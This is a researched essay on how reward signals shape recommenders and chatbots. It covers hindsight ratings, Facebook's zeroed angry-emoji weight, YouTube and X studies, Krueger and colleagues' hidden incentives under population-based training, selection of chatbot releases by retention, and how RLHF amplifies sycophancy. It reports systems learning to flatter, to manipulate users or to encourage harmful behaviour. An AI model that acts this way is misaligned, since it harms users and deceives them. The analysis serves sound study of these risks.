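Carroll and colleagues say that standard training on annotators' comparisons resembles final reward too, since annotators judge a reply after reading it. By then the reply may have flattered or persuaded them, but they haven't seen the outcome of following its advice. A rating at the end of a chat can therefore reward both false forecasts and changed preferences. Waiting for the outcome corrects the forecasts but not the changed preferences, and it gives a chatbot that talks to the same person every day more time to change them.

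A developer can reduce this problem by having users set the standard in advance. The true utility in the shopping experiments works this way, because the customer has the requirement before the chat begins. A coaching service could likewise ask a user before the first session what would count as success, such as a month without gambling. Later it could ask both whether that happened and whether the user was satisfied. The chatbot would then get no reward for success if the user was still gambling, even if the user was satisfied.

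The drawback is that people sometimes have good reasons to change their goals. A user who asked for help winning a promotion and then decided to leave the company might be right, but the result would be a failure if judged by the original goal. If the later rating conflicts with that judgment, the developer could leave the case out of training and have a person examine it.

### Sparse and noisy answers

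Few people give a rating weeks later. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared film-site members' guesses of how they would rate films they hadn't seen with the ratings they later entered. The site showed the prompt asking for a guess 3.0 million times to 22,382 members. This yielded 551 usable pairs, about one for every 5,400 prompts, with a median gap of 58 days. A later timestamp did not guarantee that the member had watched the film. Of 284 ratings entered within a day of the guess, 202 came within half an hour, and the researchers excluded them all.

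The members predicted their own ratings more accurately than recommender systems did, so people's forecasts have some value. They are probably most useful when the evidence behind them does not come from the system that benefits from a high forecast.

Later ratings are also noisier, since a person's satisfaction with career advice depends on the economy, their boss and their health as well as on the advice. If these influences double the standard deviation of the ratings, detecting the same difference between two chatbots takes four times as many ratings. If, in addition, everyone answers at the end of a chat but only one user in ten answers a later survey, detecting that difference takes 40 times as many conversations. The users who answer may also not be typical, because those the advice hurt most may have stopped using the service.

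### Waiting 60 days for a podcast

Spotify's podcast recommender shows how delay slows learning. It multiplied the chance that a user would start a show by the number of days the user would then be expected to listen over the next 60. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues explain in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) that the system could learn nothing about expected listening days from anyone who had started a show within the past 60 days. It therefore gave new shows a standard estimate, whatever their content.

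In simulations based on real listening records, Zhang and colleagues compared an algorithm that waited for the full 60-day result with one that used only whether people returned to a show the next day. Both chose about equally badly for the first 60 days, after which the one that waited improved. But when the researchers replaced one of the 60 available shows every day, it did no better than the next-day algorithm, and sometimes slightly worse, because it was always learning about shows that were no longer available.

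Chatbot developers have the same problem with new versions. If a company released a version every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor reports, it would release 288 versions before the first 60-day rating arrived.

Zhang and colleagues used each day's listening as it came in. Their algorithm learns from older shows how early listening relates to the 60-day total, and updates its estimate for a new show daily. Its predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. In a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of users, the researchers compared this method with a version that waited for complete results. With the new method, recommendations of recent shows led to over 50% more days of listening per recommendation displayed. Across all shows the gain was 7%, with slightly fewer first listens. But the method depends heavily on past data. In the simulations, it did about as badly as waiting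 when the researchers replaced what it had learned from older shows with uninformative assumptions.

A chatbot developer who copied this method could bring back the problem that hindsight was meant to solve, because a chatbot writes its own replies, while Spotify's algorithm chooses among existing shows. If grateful messages on the first day usually precede a good outcome, training on the predicted outcome would teach the chatbot to elicit gratitude, whether or not its advice was good. The developer would have to keep checking the predictions against what later happened to users of the current version.

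Days of listening also aren't fully hindsight feedback, because people can return to something out of habit and regret it. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same method, says that long-term measures such as revenue, retention and habitual engagement better capture both users' satisfaction and platforms' goals. A company can increase all three without asking users whether they are glad they followed a recommendation.

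### One late rating for many replies

To show why it is hard to assign credit to single replies, Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Saying once that the romantic interest is probably busy may be reasonable. Repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even if no single reply was clearly wrong.

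They describe three ways to train on such outcomes, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. Before using these scores, researchers would have to show that the qualities predict good outcomes. The second is to train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation and use its predictions as a more frequent reward. The third is to compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity followed. This avoids dividing the credit between replies, but someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

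Following up with people also raises privacy concerns, since a company would need to know what happened in their lives after the chat. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and propose letting users opt in and collecting as little data as possible. They suggest using follow-ups days or weeks later for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Evaluation needs far fewer answers than training. In Liang and colleagues' study, about 100 people per chatbot were enough to detect a drop from an immediate rating of 3.74 to a later rating of 2.65.

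## Leaving some reactions out of the reward on deployed services

Ratings that arrive weeks after a conversation are scarce. A company that runs a feed can also change what it rewards using only the reactions it already records, by editing the weights in its ranking formula. Written as a formula, the weighted sum that LinkedIn, X and most other large services use is roughly

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

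Here each *p* is the predicted chance of a reaction and each *w* is its weight in points. If the company sets a weight to zero, that prediction no longer affects the order of the feed, even if the model keeps making it.

Suppose that a like is worth 1 point, that the "love" and "angry" emoji are worth 5 points each, and that comments don't count. The model predicts these reactions to two posts:

| Post | Like | Love | Angry | Comment |
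|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a political scandal | 4% | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Photo of a friend's baby | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0.5% |

The scandal scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.34 and the photo 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30, so the scandal comes first. With the angry emoji at zero, the scandal drops to 0.04 and the photo comes first.

Now suppose the company also gives 15 points for a comment. The scandal gains 0.45 and the photo 0.075, so the scandal leads again, by 0.49 to 0.375, even though the angry emoji still counts for nothing. Angry people also write comments, so the formula still favours posts that make them angry. To remove that incentive, the company would have to find every counted reaction that anger makes more likely.

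### Facebook's angry emoji

The weights in the example resemble ones that Facebook used. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstructed their history from internal documents in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes because posts that drew many emoji tended to keep people on the site. It lowered the figure to four in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, low-quality news and misinformation about politics and health. Staff proposed lower weights for anger more than once that year, without success. In 2020, Facebook cut every emoji reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

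According to the documents, people then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. This is the clearest case of a large service dropping a single reaction. But Merrill and Oremus give no effect sizes and don't describe a comparison group. Facebook also changed other signals around that time. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. Dropping the angry emoji may therefore not explain all of the improvement.

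The emoji's rarity may help explain why activity held up. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion for "like". Even at five points each, the angry clicks were worth only about 3% as much as the likes. A reaction that rare can push a few very provocative posts to the top while hardly affecting the average post.

Facebook had also tried to lower harmful posts' scores after calculating them. An average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit and a few posts reached a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed. Giving a reaction zero weight avoids this problem because its points never enter the sum.

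Ignoring angry reactions also discards information that may be useful for demoting posts, even if it shouldn't be used to promote them. In 2019 Facebook began demoting posts with disproportionately many angry reactions, though its effect is unclear from the documents. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with people from seven platforms, describes a later Facebook test of a similar idea. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the "x" that hides a post and used its predictions to rank posts lower. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" became 8% to 10% less common.

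### Comments and shares on political posts

In 2021 Facebook went further for posts about politics and social issues, which it calls civic content. It stopped ranking these posts higher based on predicted comments or shares, according to an internal statement published by the *Wall Street Journal* and quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they ranked civic and health posts.

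The review explains why a company might treat these topics differently. Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality, a broad term covering measures such as informativeness, toxicity and spam. Several had found this relationship stronger for political and health posts, and especially strong for posts that spread through long chains of sharing. A cooking video may draw many comments because it is good, so ignoring comments on all posts would discard more useful information than ignoring them only on political ones.

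Cunningham and colleagues give no measurement of the 2021 change's effect. They do report a related test from 2020, in which Facebook added a prediction of whether users would call a political post "worth your time". Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Facebook could also have kept the reactions and changed how it counted them. An internal study of comments in 2020 found that those appealing to a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those appealing to one side. A formula that gives credit only for approval from both sides still needs people's reactions, but gives less advantage to a post that pleases one party by insulting the other.

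### From clicks to watch time to stars on YouTube

YouTube has twice changed what its recommendation system aims for. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on one promising title after another and finds only people talking about the match in their bedrooms. When the system aimed for clicks, it counted each of these clicks as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%, but Cunningham and colleagues report that more people kept using the service in the long run.

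Watch time has a similar flaw, because people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Few viewers answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers and checks its predictions against real answers held out of training.

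This model does the same job as a chatbot's reward model, and its errors matter in the same way. One platform at the 2024 workshop said that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation (0.2 squared). Such a model may still improve a feed on average over billions of views, but it is poor at predicting whether a particular person will be glad to have watched a particular video.

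Platforms also have to choose what a survey asks and which answers it offers. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often give different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. On ordinary five-point scales nearly everyone picks 4 or 5, and YouTube once offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" above a single negative option.

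Star ratings can't correct for viewers whom the videos have already persuaded. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Fortune (2019) similarly noted that loyal fans of popular YouTubers tend to give very positive answers whatever critics think. YouTube therefore overrides satisfaction for some topics. People rate how authoritative or "borderline" a channel is, a model extends their ratings to all videos, and the ranking demotes the borderline ones. After this began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

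YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, whereas many workshop participants had found that low quality is associated with high engagement. Both may be right, since most people can find flat-earth videos boring and still respond to angry political posts.

YouTube added the surveys but still uses clicks, watch time, likes and shares as signals, so its history is also not really a case of withholding. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, despite its public emphasis on satisfaction.

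### What people say they want to see

A more radical change would be to rank posts only by what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) estimated the effects of doing this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, through each user's browser, the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, they rated the emotions it expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

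The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
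| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, engagement conflicted with what people said they wanted. Stanford University (2026) describes a newer study that similarly found X's algorithmic feed was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

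Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. This list contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than the algorithm's list, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility removed much of it without showing people more tweets from their own side.

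Nobody used the sorted list as a feed, and it could draw on only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other political side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives some reason to think that following users' stated wishes need not narrow a feed. Young adults in that study arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, but they contained about as much news from the other political side as the engagement feed.

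How a service asks users for their preferences may also matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of people who had described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, 29% preferred the baseline, and the rest were neutral. Among people who had set their preferences by hand in a structured form, 33% preferred their own feed and 28% preferred the baseline.

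### Quality, retention and time spent

Leaving out one reaction reduces use of a service far less than leaving out all of them. In the 2020 election study, roughly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, in these comparisons, switching to a chronological feed also removed the quality scores used in the normal ranking, which may be why the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

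The review's evidence on quality scores also shows how stopping a test after a month can mislead a company about its own interests. Facebook removed many of these scores for a random group of users. Clickbait and pages full of advertisements were among the main things affected. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had recovered after three months.

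The case for surveys is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but others weren't, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence. Many of their results come from company documents or the recollections of people who worked on the systems, which makes them valuable but hard to check.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) summarises a recent experiment on the social network Bluesky in which outside researchers, led by William Brady, controlled the algorithm themselves. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 people each used a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that limited very frequent posters and toxic posts. The engagement feed contained roughly 37%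 more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed.

In the browser-extension experiment by Stray and colleagues, alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between parties. They also lowered daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Reported experiences worsened most with added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes, so some of what makes a feed less divisive may also make it less pleasant.

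### Harmful posts and learned manipulation

Most of these studies counted harmful posts or asked how people felt. Fewer harmful posts are a benefit, but they don't show that a system has learned to manipulate less. A feed that leaves the angry emoji out of its reward could show half as much misinformation and still have learned that a certain run of posts makes people anxious and that anxious people scroll for longer. A feed might also show plenty of misinformation because the misinformation is popular, without having learned to manipulate people.

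Milli and colleagues' results come closest to manipulation as defined here. Compared with the latest political tweets from accounts they followed, people wanted the algorithm's political tweets less, felt angrier after reading them and had a worse view of the other side. If the anger also led to the replies and retweets that the algorithm was predicting, influence that users may not have endorsed was raising the score. The audit didn't test whether the anger had this effect, and because it took a single snapshot of each feed, it couldn't show whether the algorithm had changed anyone over time.

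Brady's experiment followed people for two months and found no significant effect of the engagement feed on what they posted, liked or shared. This is some evidence against a strong feedback loop, in which the feed changes people in ways that make them engage more. But such a loop could still exist over longer periods or in people's viewing habits.

A platform could test this fairly by randomly assigning groups of users, for several months, to a ranker trained with predicted comments or one trained without them. It could then check whether the two rankers chose differently where a post could change someone's later behaviour. None of the Facebook, YouTube or X studies did this.

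Weights also influence what people post. Facebook often set high weights on new features to encourage their use, and a live video could once count for up to 600 times as much as other posts. Publishers and politicians noticed which kinds of posts did well. A zero weight may therefore do more good after a year than after a month, once angry posts no longer benefit their authors. An experiment that changes the feed of a few thousand readers can't detect this effect, because the authors still write for everyone else.

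### Users who play to the algorithm

A company that relies on signals people choose to give, such as likes or "not interested" clicks, assumes that people use them to say what they think of a post. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. After exclusions, they analysed 657 participants, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave a third group no such information. All three groups heard randomly chosen songs, so any difference between the groups came from what they believed about the algorithm.

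People who thought likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups. People told about listening time seemed to vary it more from song to song, but this could have been chance (p = 0.06).

A different piece of information did change listening time. At the start, the researchers had told a random half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people spent less time on each song, gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, apparently hurrying to teach the algorithm their taste.

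Some participants may have done what the instructions seemed to ask for. That can't be the whole explanation, because people told only about listening time also gave three fewer likes and dislikes than the group that received no information. In a later survey, about 47% described adapting their behaviour on the services they normally use, though a chatbot sorted these answers and its counts varied a good deal. One person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk.

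If a company drops viewing time from the reward and announces that only likes count, likes will rise even if people enjoy the service no more than before, so comparing the totals before and after would be misleading. People will also use likes partly to tell the algorithm what they want. That may be an improvement, since someone who likes a punk song to get more punk is stating a wish on purpose, but the algorithm will go wrong if it treats the like as praise for that one song. Viewing time might reflect people's interests more accurately, because they no longer need to control it. The company could then use viewing time to check its service while still leaving it out of the reward.

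The opposite misunderstanding can also occur. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once encouraged users to click the angry emoji on things they disliked, while the formula treated each click as a reason to show more of the same. Organised groups also exploit chosen signals. Cunningham and colleagues describe people reporting or blocking accounts to push them down in other users' feeds, and platforms responding by capping the effect of such reports.

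The larger difficulty is that few people use the controls. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users do, apart from following accounts. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% turned the option on, but 35% left it on when it was the default. A feed that used only deliberate choices would have almost no data about most of its users.

### Rules on signals for children

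In its guidelines on protecting minors, the European Commission (2025) asks online platforms to prioritise "explicit user-provided signals", such as chosen topics, survey answers, reports and requests to see less of something. Platforms should use "implicit engagement-based signals", such as viewing time and click rates, only after assessing whether this is in the child's best interests. They should also collect no behavioural data from outside the platform, let children reset their feeds permanently, and make sure their feedback has a quick and lasting effect. The Commission cites Milli and colleagues' audit among its evidence that recommenders can amplify harmful content.

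The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will refer to them when judging whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*. The act also lets users of the largest platforms choose a feed that isn't based on profiling.

The distinction between explicit and implicit signals offers limited protection. Clicking an angry emoji is deliberate feedback, and the Commission's definition doesn't mention likes or emoji, so a platform could argue that Facebook's most harmful signal was explicit. A platform that predicts survey answers for children who never filled one in will also probably base the predictions on what they watch and click. It would then be using implicit signals to predict explicit ones, and would still have to justify using the implicit signals under the guidelines.

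The Commission asks platforms with built-in chatbots to assess the risks first, leave the chatbot off until a child chooses to use it, make it easy to turn off, and warn throughout the conversation that its answers may be wrong. The guidance on explicit and implicit signals covers recommender systems and does not address which reactions a company may use to train a chatbot's replies.

### Chatbot developers' pledges on time spent

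In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it judged ChatGPT by whether people had done what they came to do, not by time spent or clicks. It said it also paid attention to whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly says that people should return to Claude because it is of real value to them and not out of compulsion.

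These statements cover less than they may seem to. A company can ignore session length and still favour a chatbot that people feel they can't do without, since return visits are also engagement. Anthropic's text describes how the model should behave but doesn't list which reactions enter its reward. A promise about time spent also doesn't cover thumbs-up ratings, and the simulated therapist learned to encourage harmful behaviour from ratings of that kind, with no reward for longer conversations.

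### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test what a service shows. Milli and colleagues compared two Twitter feeds by collecting one through volunteers' browsers and requesting the other through Twitter's API. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports an audit in which using YouTube's feedback buttons had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. In an accompanying survey of 300 American adults, 44% didn't know the "not interested" button existed. Researchers can test chatbots similarly, as De Freitas and colleagues did by saying goodbye to companion apps.

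Checking which reactions produced the behaviour is much harder. Facebook doesn't publish its weights or the more than 10,000 signals it says it can use, and the public learned of the angry emoji's weight from internal documents. A company spokesperson told Merrill and Oremus in 2021 that the weight was still zero, but users couldn't confirm this from their feeds. YouTube may not have a fixed set of weights to publish. One of its directors told PPC Land that a signal's importance varies between people and devices, and over time. X has published weights, but its released code leaves out parts of the running system.

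Regulators can get more information than researchers can. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems to the European Commission on request. To verify that a platform had dropped viewing time, an inspector would need the current formula and the training targets of each model that feeds into it, because a "quality" score trained to predict long visits would reintroduce viewing time indirectly.

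## How withheld reactions return through model selection and earlier training

Even if an inspector confirms that a platform trains none of its ranking models on viewing time, the platform may still use viewing time to choose which version of its feed to keep. It can build several versions, compare how long people use each one, and keep the one they use longest.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how this kind of choice can bring back an incentive that training had left out. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It can make them more predictable by driving away people who are hard to predict or by changing what the others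 want. Such shifts aren't always harmful. A good collision alarm changes its own data, because drivers who heed it have fewer crashes.

An incentive is present, in their terms, if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner if, even with unlimited training, the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise, it is revealed. Myopic training hides the incentive to change users but does not remove it. Later clicks still depend on the earlier recommendation, so a change in the training method can reveal the incentive again. A path-specific objective instead removes the benefit of changing users from the reward.

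### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests in which a learner that discovers such an incentive will almost certainly act on it. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
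| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 on the next step, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Despite its name, cooperation here corresponds to steering a user, because the agent gives up reward now for more later. An agent trained only on immediate reward should defect, which the researchers count as passing.

Ordinary myopic training almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, and the selection step used only the reward from the last step of the interval. With large populations, the agents nevertheless often learned to cooperate, and more frequent selection made this more likely.

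An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how selection favours cooperation. Five agents are cooperating and earning 0 each when one starts to defect. It earns 0.5 on that step, so selection copies it over one of the others. The copy also earns 0.5 the first time it defects. After that, both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators still earn 0, and selection gradually replaces the defectors with cooperators. An agent gains from defecting only once, so agents with a cooperative past do better over repeated rounds.

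In the other test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step and reduces the error on the next. Ordinary training did not produce such guesses, while population-based training often did.

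Selection can reveal the incentive by rewarding results over a longer period than the training step does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that raised total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so a longer period can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that selection also favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is collecting the benefit.

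The same correlation can distort Q-learning's estimates even with no weight on future rewards and no selection. The algorithm estimates the value of each choice from the average reward that followed it. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats whichever choice it currently rates higher, so its cooperative moves mostly follow cooperation and earn 0. If it switches to defecting, its defections soon follow other defections and earn −0.5, which lowers the estimate for defecting until cooperating looks as good again. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps did not fix this.

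These failures occurred only when the agent started with one artificial memory of receiving a reward of −0.5 for defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without those starting conditions, Q-learning always defected. The result proves that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives no estimate of how often a commercial system would fail this way.

### Faster changes in simulated news readers

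Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with different types of reader. Farquhar and colleagues later tested path-specific objectives in a similar simulation. In both simulations, readers grew more interested in whatever topic they saw, and their interest affected how likely they were to return. Krueger and colleagues' recommenders learned to predict which article a reader would click.

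Twenty recommenders each served their own copy of the readership. Half of the experiments replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps. This selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and readers' interests ended up further from where they started. The readership typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

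Higher accuracy alone speeds up the change in readers, as in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection produced more change than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy, probably because weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive. Below that level, it produced less. A company that tested a selection procedure on a weak prototype could therefore miss a problem that appears in the finished product.

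The experiment gives little evidence of how large the effect would be on real readers, because the researchers programmed the readers to change. The results also held only when the different types of readers were about equally common at the start and the readership changed faster than individual interests did.

### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy is context swapping, in which the developer runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates gives up some reward, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. If there are more copies than steps between selections, the next selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced.

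In the two simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also made Q-learning pass in every run.

Withholding reactions failed in the news simulation. With model selection, it made no significant difference to how much or how fast readers changed. Without selection, it mainly made learning harder. The simulation used twenty copies of the recommender and ten steps between selections, so the failure did not come from recommenders returning to the same readers too soon.

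Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies' readerships become less alike over time. A recommender that has learned to serve sports readers may move to a copy where most readers now follow politics, which makes its earlier training of little use. The game doesn't have this problem because the best response is the same in every copy.

Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that selection fills the population with closely related recommenders. If these push their readers in similar directions, a recommender that is swapped to new readers can benefit because a related one has already made them more predictable, even though swapping stops it from benefiting from its own influence.

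A platform could switch each user to a different version of the model every day. A version that built a habit on Monday would then get no credit when the user returned on Tuesday. But the platform could no longer measure how well a single version serves people over a month, and like myopic training, switching wouldn't reduce flattery.

### Release decisions as selection

A company that chooses among finished models by ratings or retention runs a slower version of the same selection step. Suppose it trains its models without user reactions, and one in ten is manipulative because of differences in data or chance. Suppose also that manipulative models always retain more users than the others. If the company trains only one model and releases it, the chance that it is manipulative is 10%. If it trains ten and releases the one with the best retention, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With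 50 models, it exceeds 99%.

Using reactions only to reject models weakens this effect. If the company drops the five models with the worst retention and picks among the other five for unrelated reasons, the chance of choosing a manipulative model falls to about 20%. The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because a manipulative model won't always have the best retention.

A single release decision also contains little information. Choosing one model from 50 conveys at most about 5.6 bits (log₂ 50), whereas a training run can use millions of ratings. One decision can select a habit that some model already has, but it can't build an elaborate strategy. Repeated decisions can have a larger effect if each new model starts from the last winner. The game results fit this reasoning, because cooperation became common in population-based training only with a large population and frequent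 selection.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, frequently selects among many candidate models using user ratings. Its founder, William Beauchamp, described the process in Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. Developers can submit any model, and Chai shows it to 5,000 users, who rate it. Chai then ranks the models by how engaging or entertaining people find them. It tests 20 to 50 models a day this way. Chai used to assign users to different models and wait 30 days to see who was still active, but it has cut that cycle to about three hours.

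The shorter test rewards a model less for slowly making someone dependent on it and more for pleasing people immediately, and Beauchamp says users love compliments from an AI. Chai also sometimes answers half the requests with one model and half with another. This happens to resemble context swapping, because each model continues conversations that the other has influenced. The interview doesn't cover whether the winning models flatter or mislead people more than the losing ones.

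User reactions seem to have influenced both OpenAI's choice of training method and its decision to release the April 2025 update, which it based partly on a trial with users. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025) that the company had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But the model did so well with users that engineers kept using the method for later updates, despite warnings from some staff about overusing it. The effect of selection is hard to isolate in this case because the reactions were also used in training.

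A company that has stopped training on user reactions can also keep using a reward model trained on old ones. Han and colleagues proposed screening new chatbots by how many heart reactions such a model predicts they would receive. Across ten versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with real hearts. They advise combining this check with others, because on its own it would mostly favour a positive tone.

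No published study appears to have compared manipulation rates between chatbots selected by user retention and chatbots selected by another standard, when all were trained without user reactions. The case against using retention to choose which chatbot to release therefore rests on the arithmetic of selection and on Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

### Annotators' taste for agreement

A developer who replaces users with annotators can still end up rewarding sycophancy if the annotators like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

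Such training usually raises the reward while penalising departures from the starting model. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes. When a user states a false belief, the model becomes more likely to agree with it exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. If β is small, this simply means a higher average reward.

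Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one, which corresponds to annotators preferring the agreeing reply 73% of the time. With β = 1, agreement rises to 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8), or about 40%. With β = 3, it reaches 83%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, β = 1 raises agreement to 2.7%. The same annotator preferences therefore add many more percentage points of agreement when the model already tends to agree.

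Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing this effect. It depends on the average log-odds of their preferring an agreeing reply to a correcting one, so strong preferences count for more. If 60% of annotators prefer agreement in nine pairs, each pair contributes ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If 99% prefer the correction in a tenth pair, it contributes −4.60. The average is then slightly negative, so the reward model would favour correction on average.

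Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, picking from a larger number made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So these reward models favoured correction on most questions, and the overall effect of training depends on which questions people ask.

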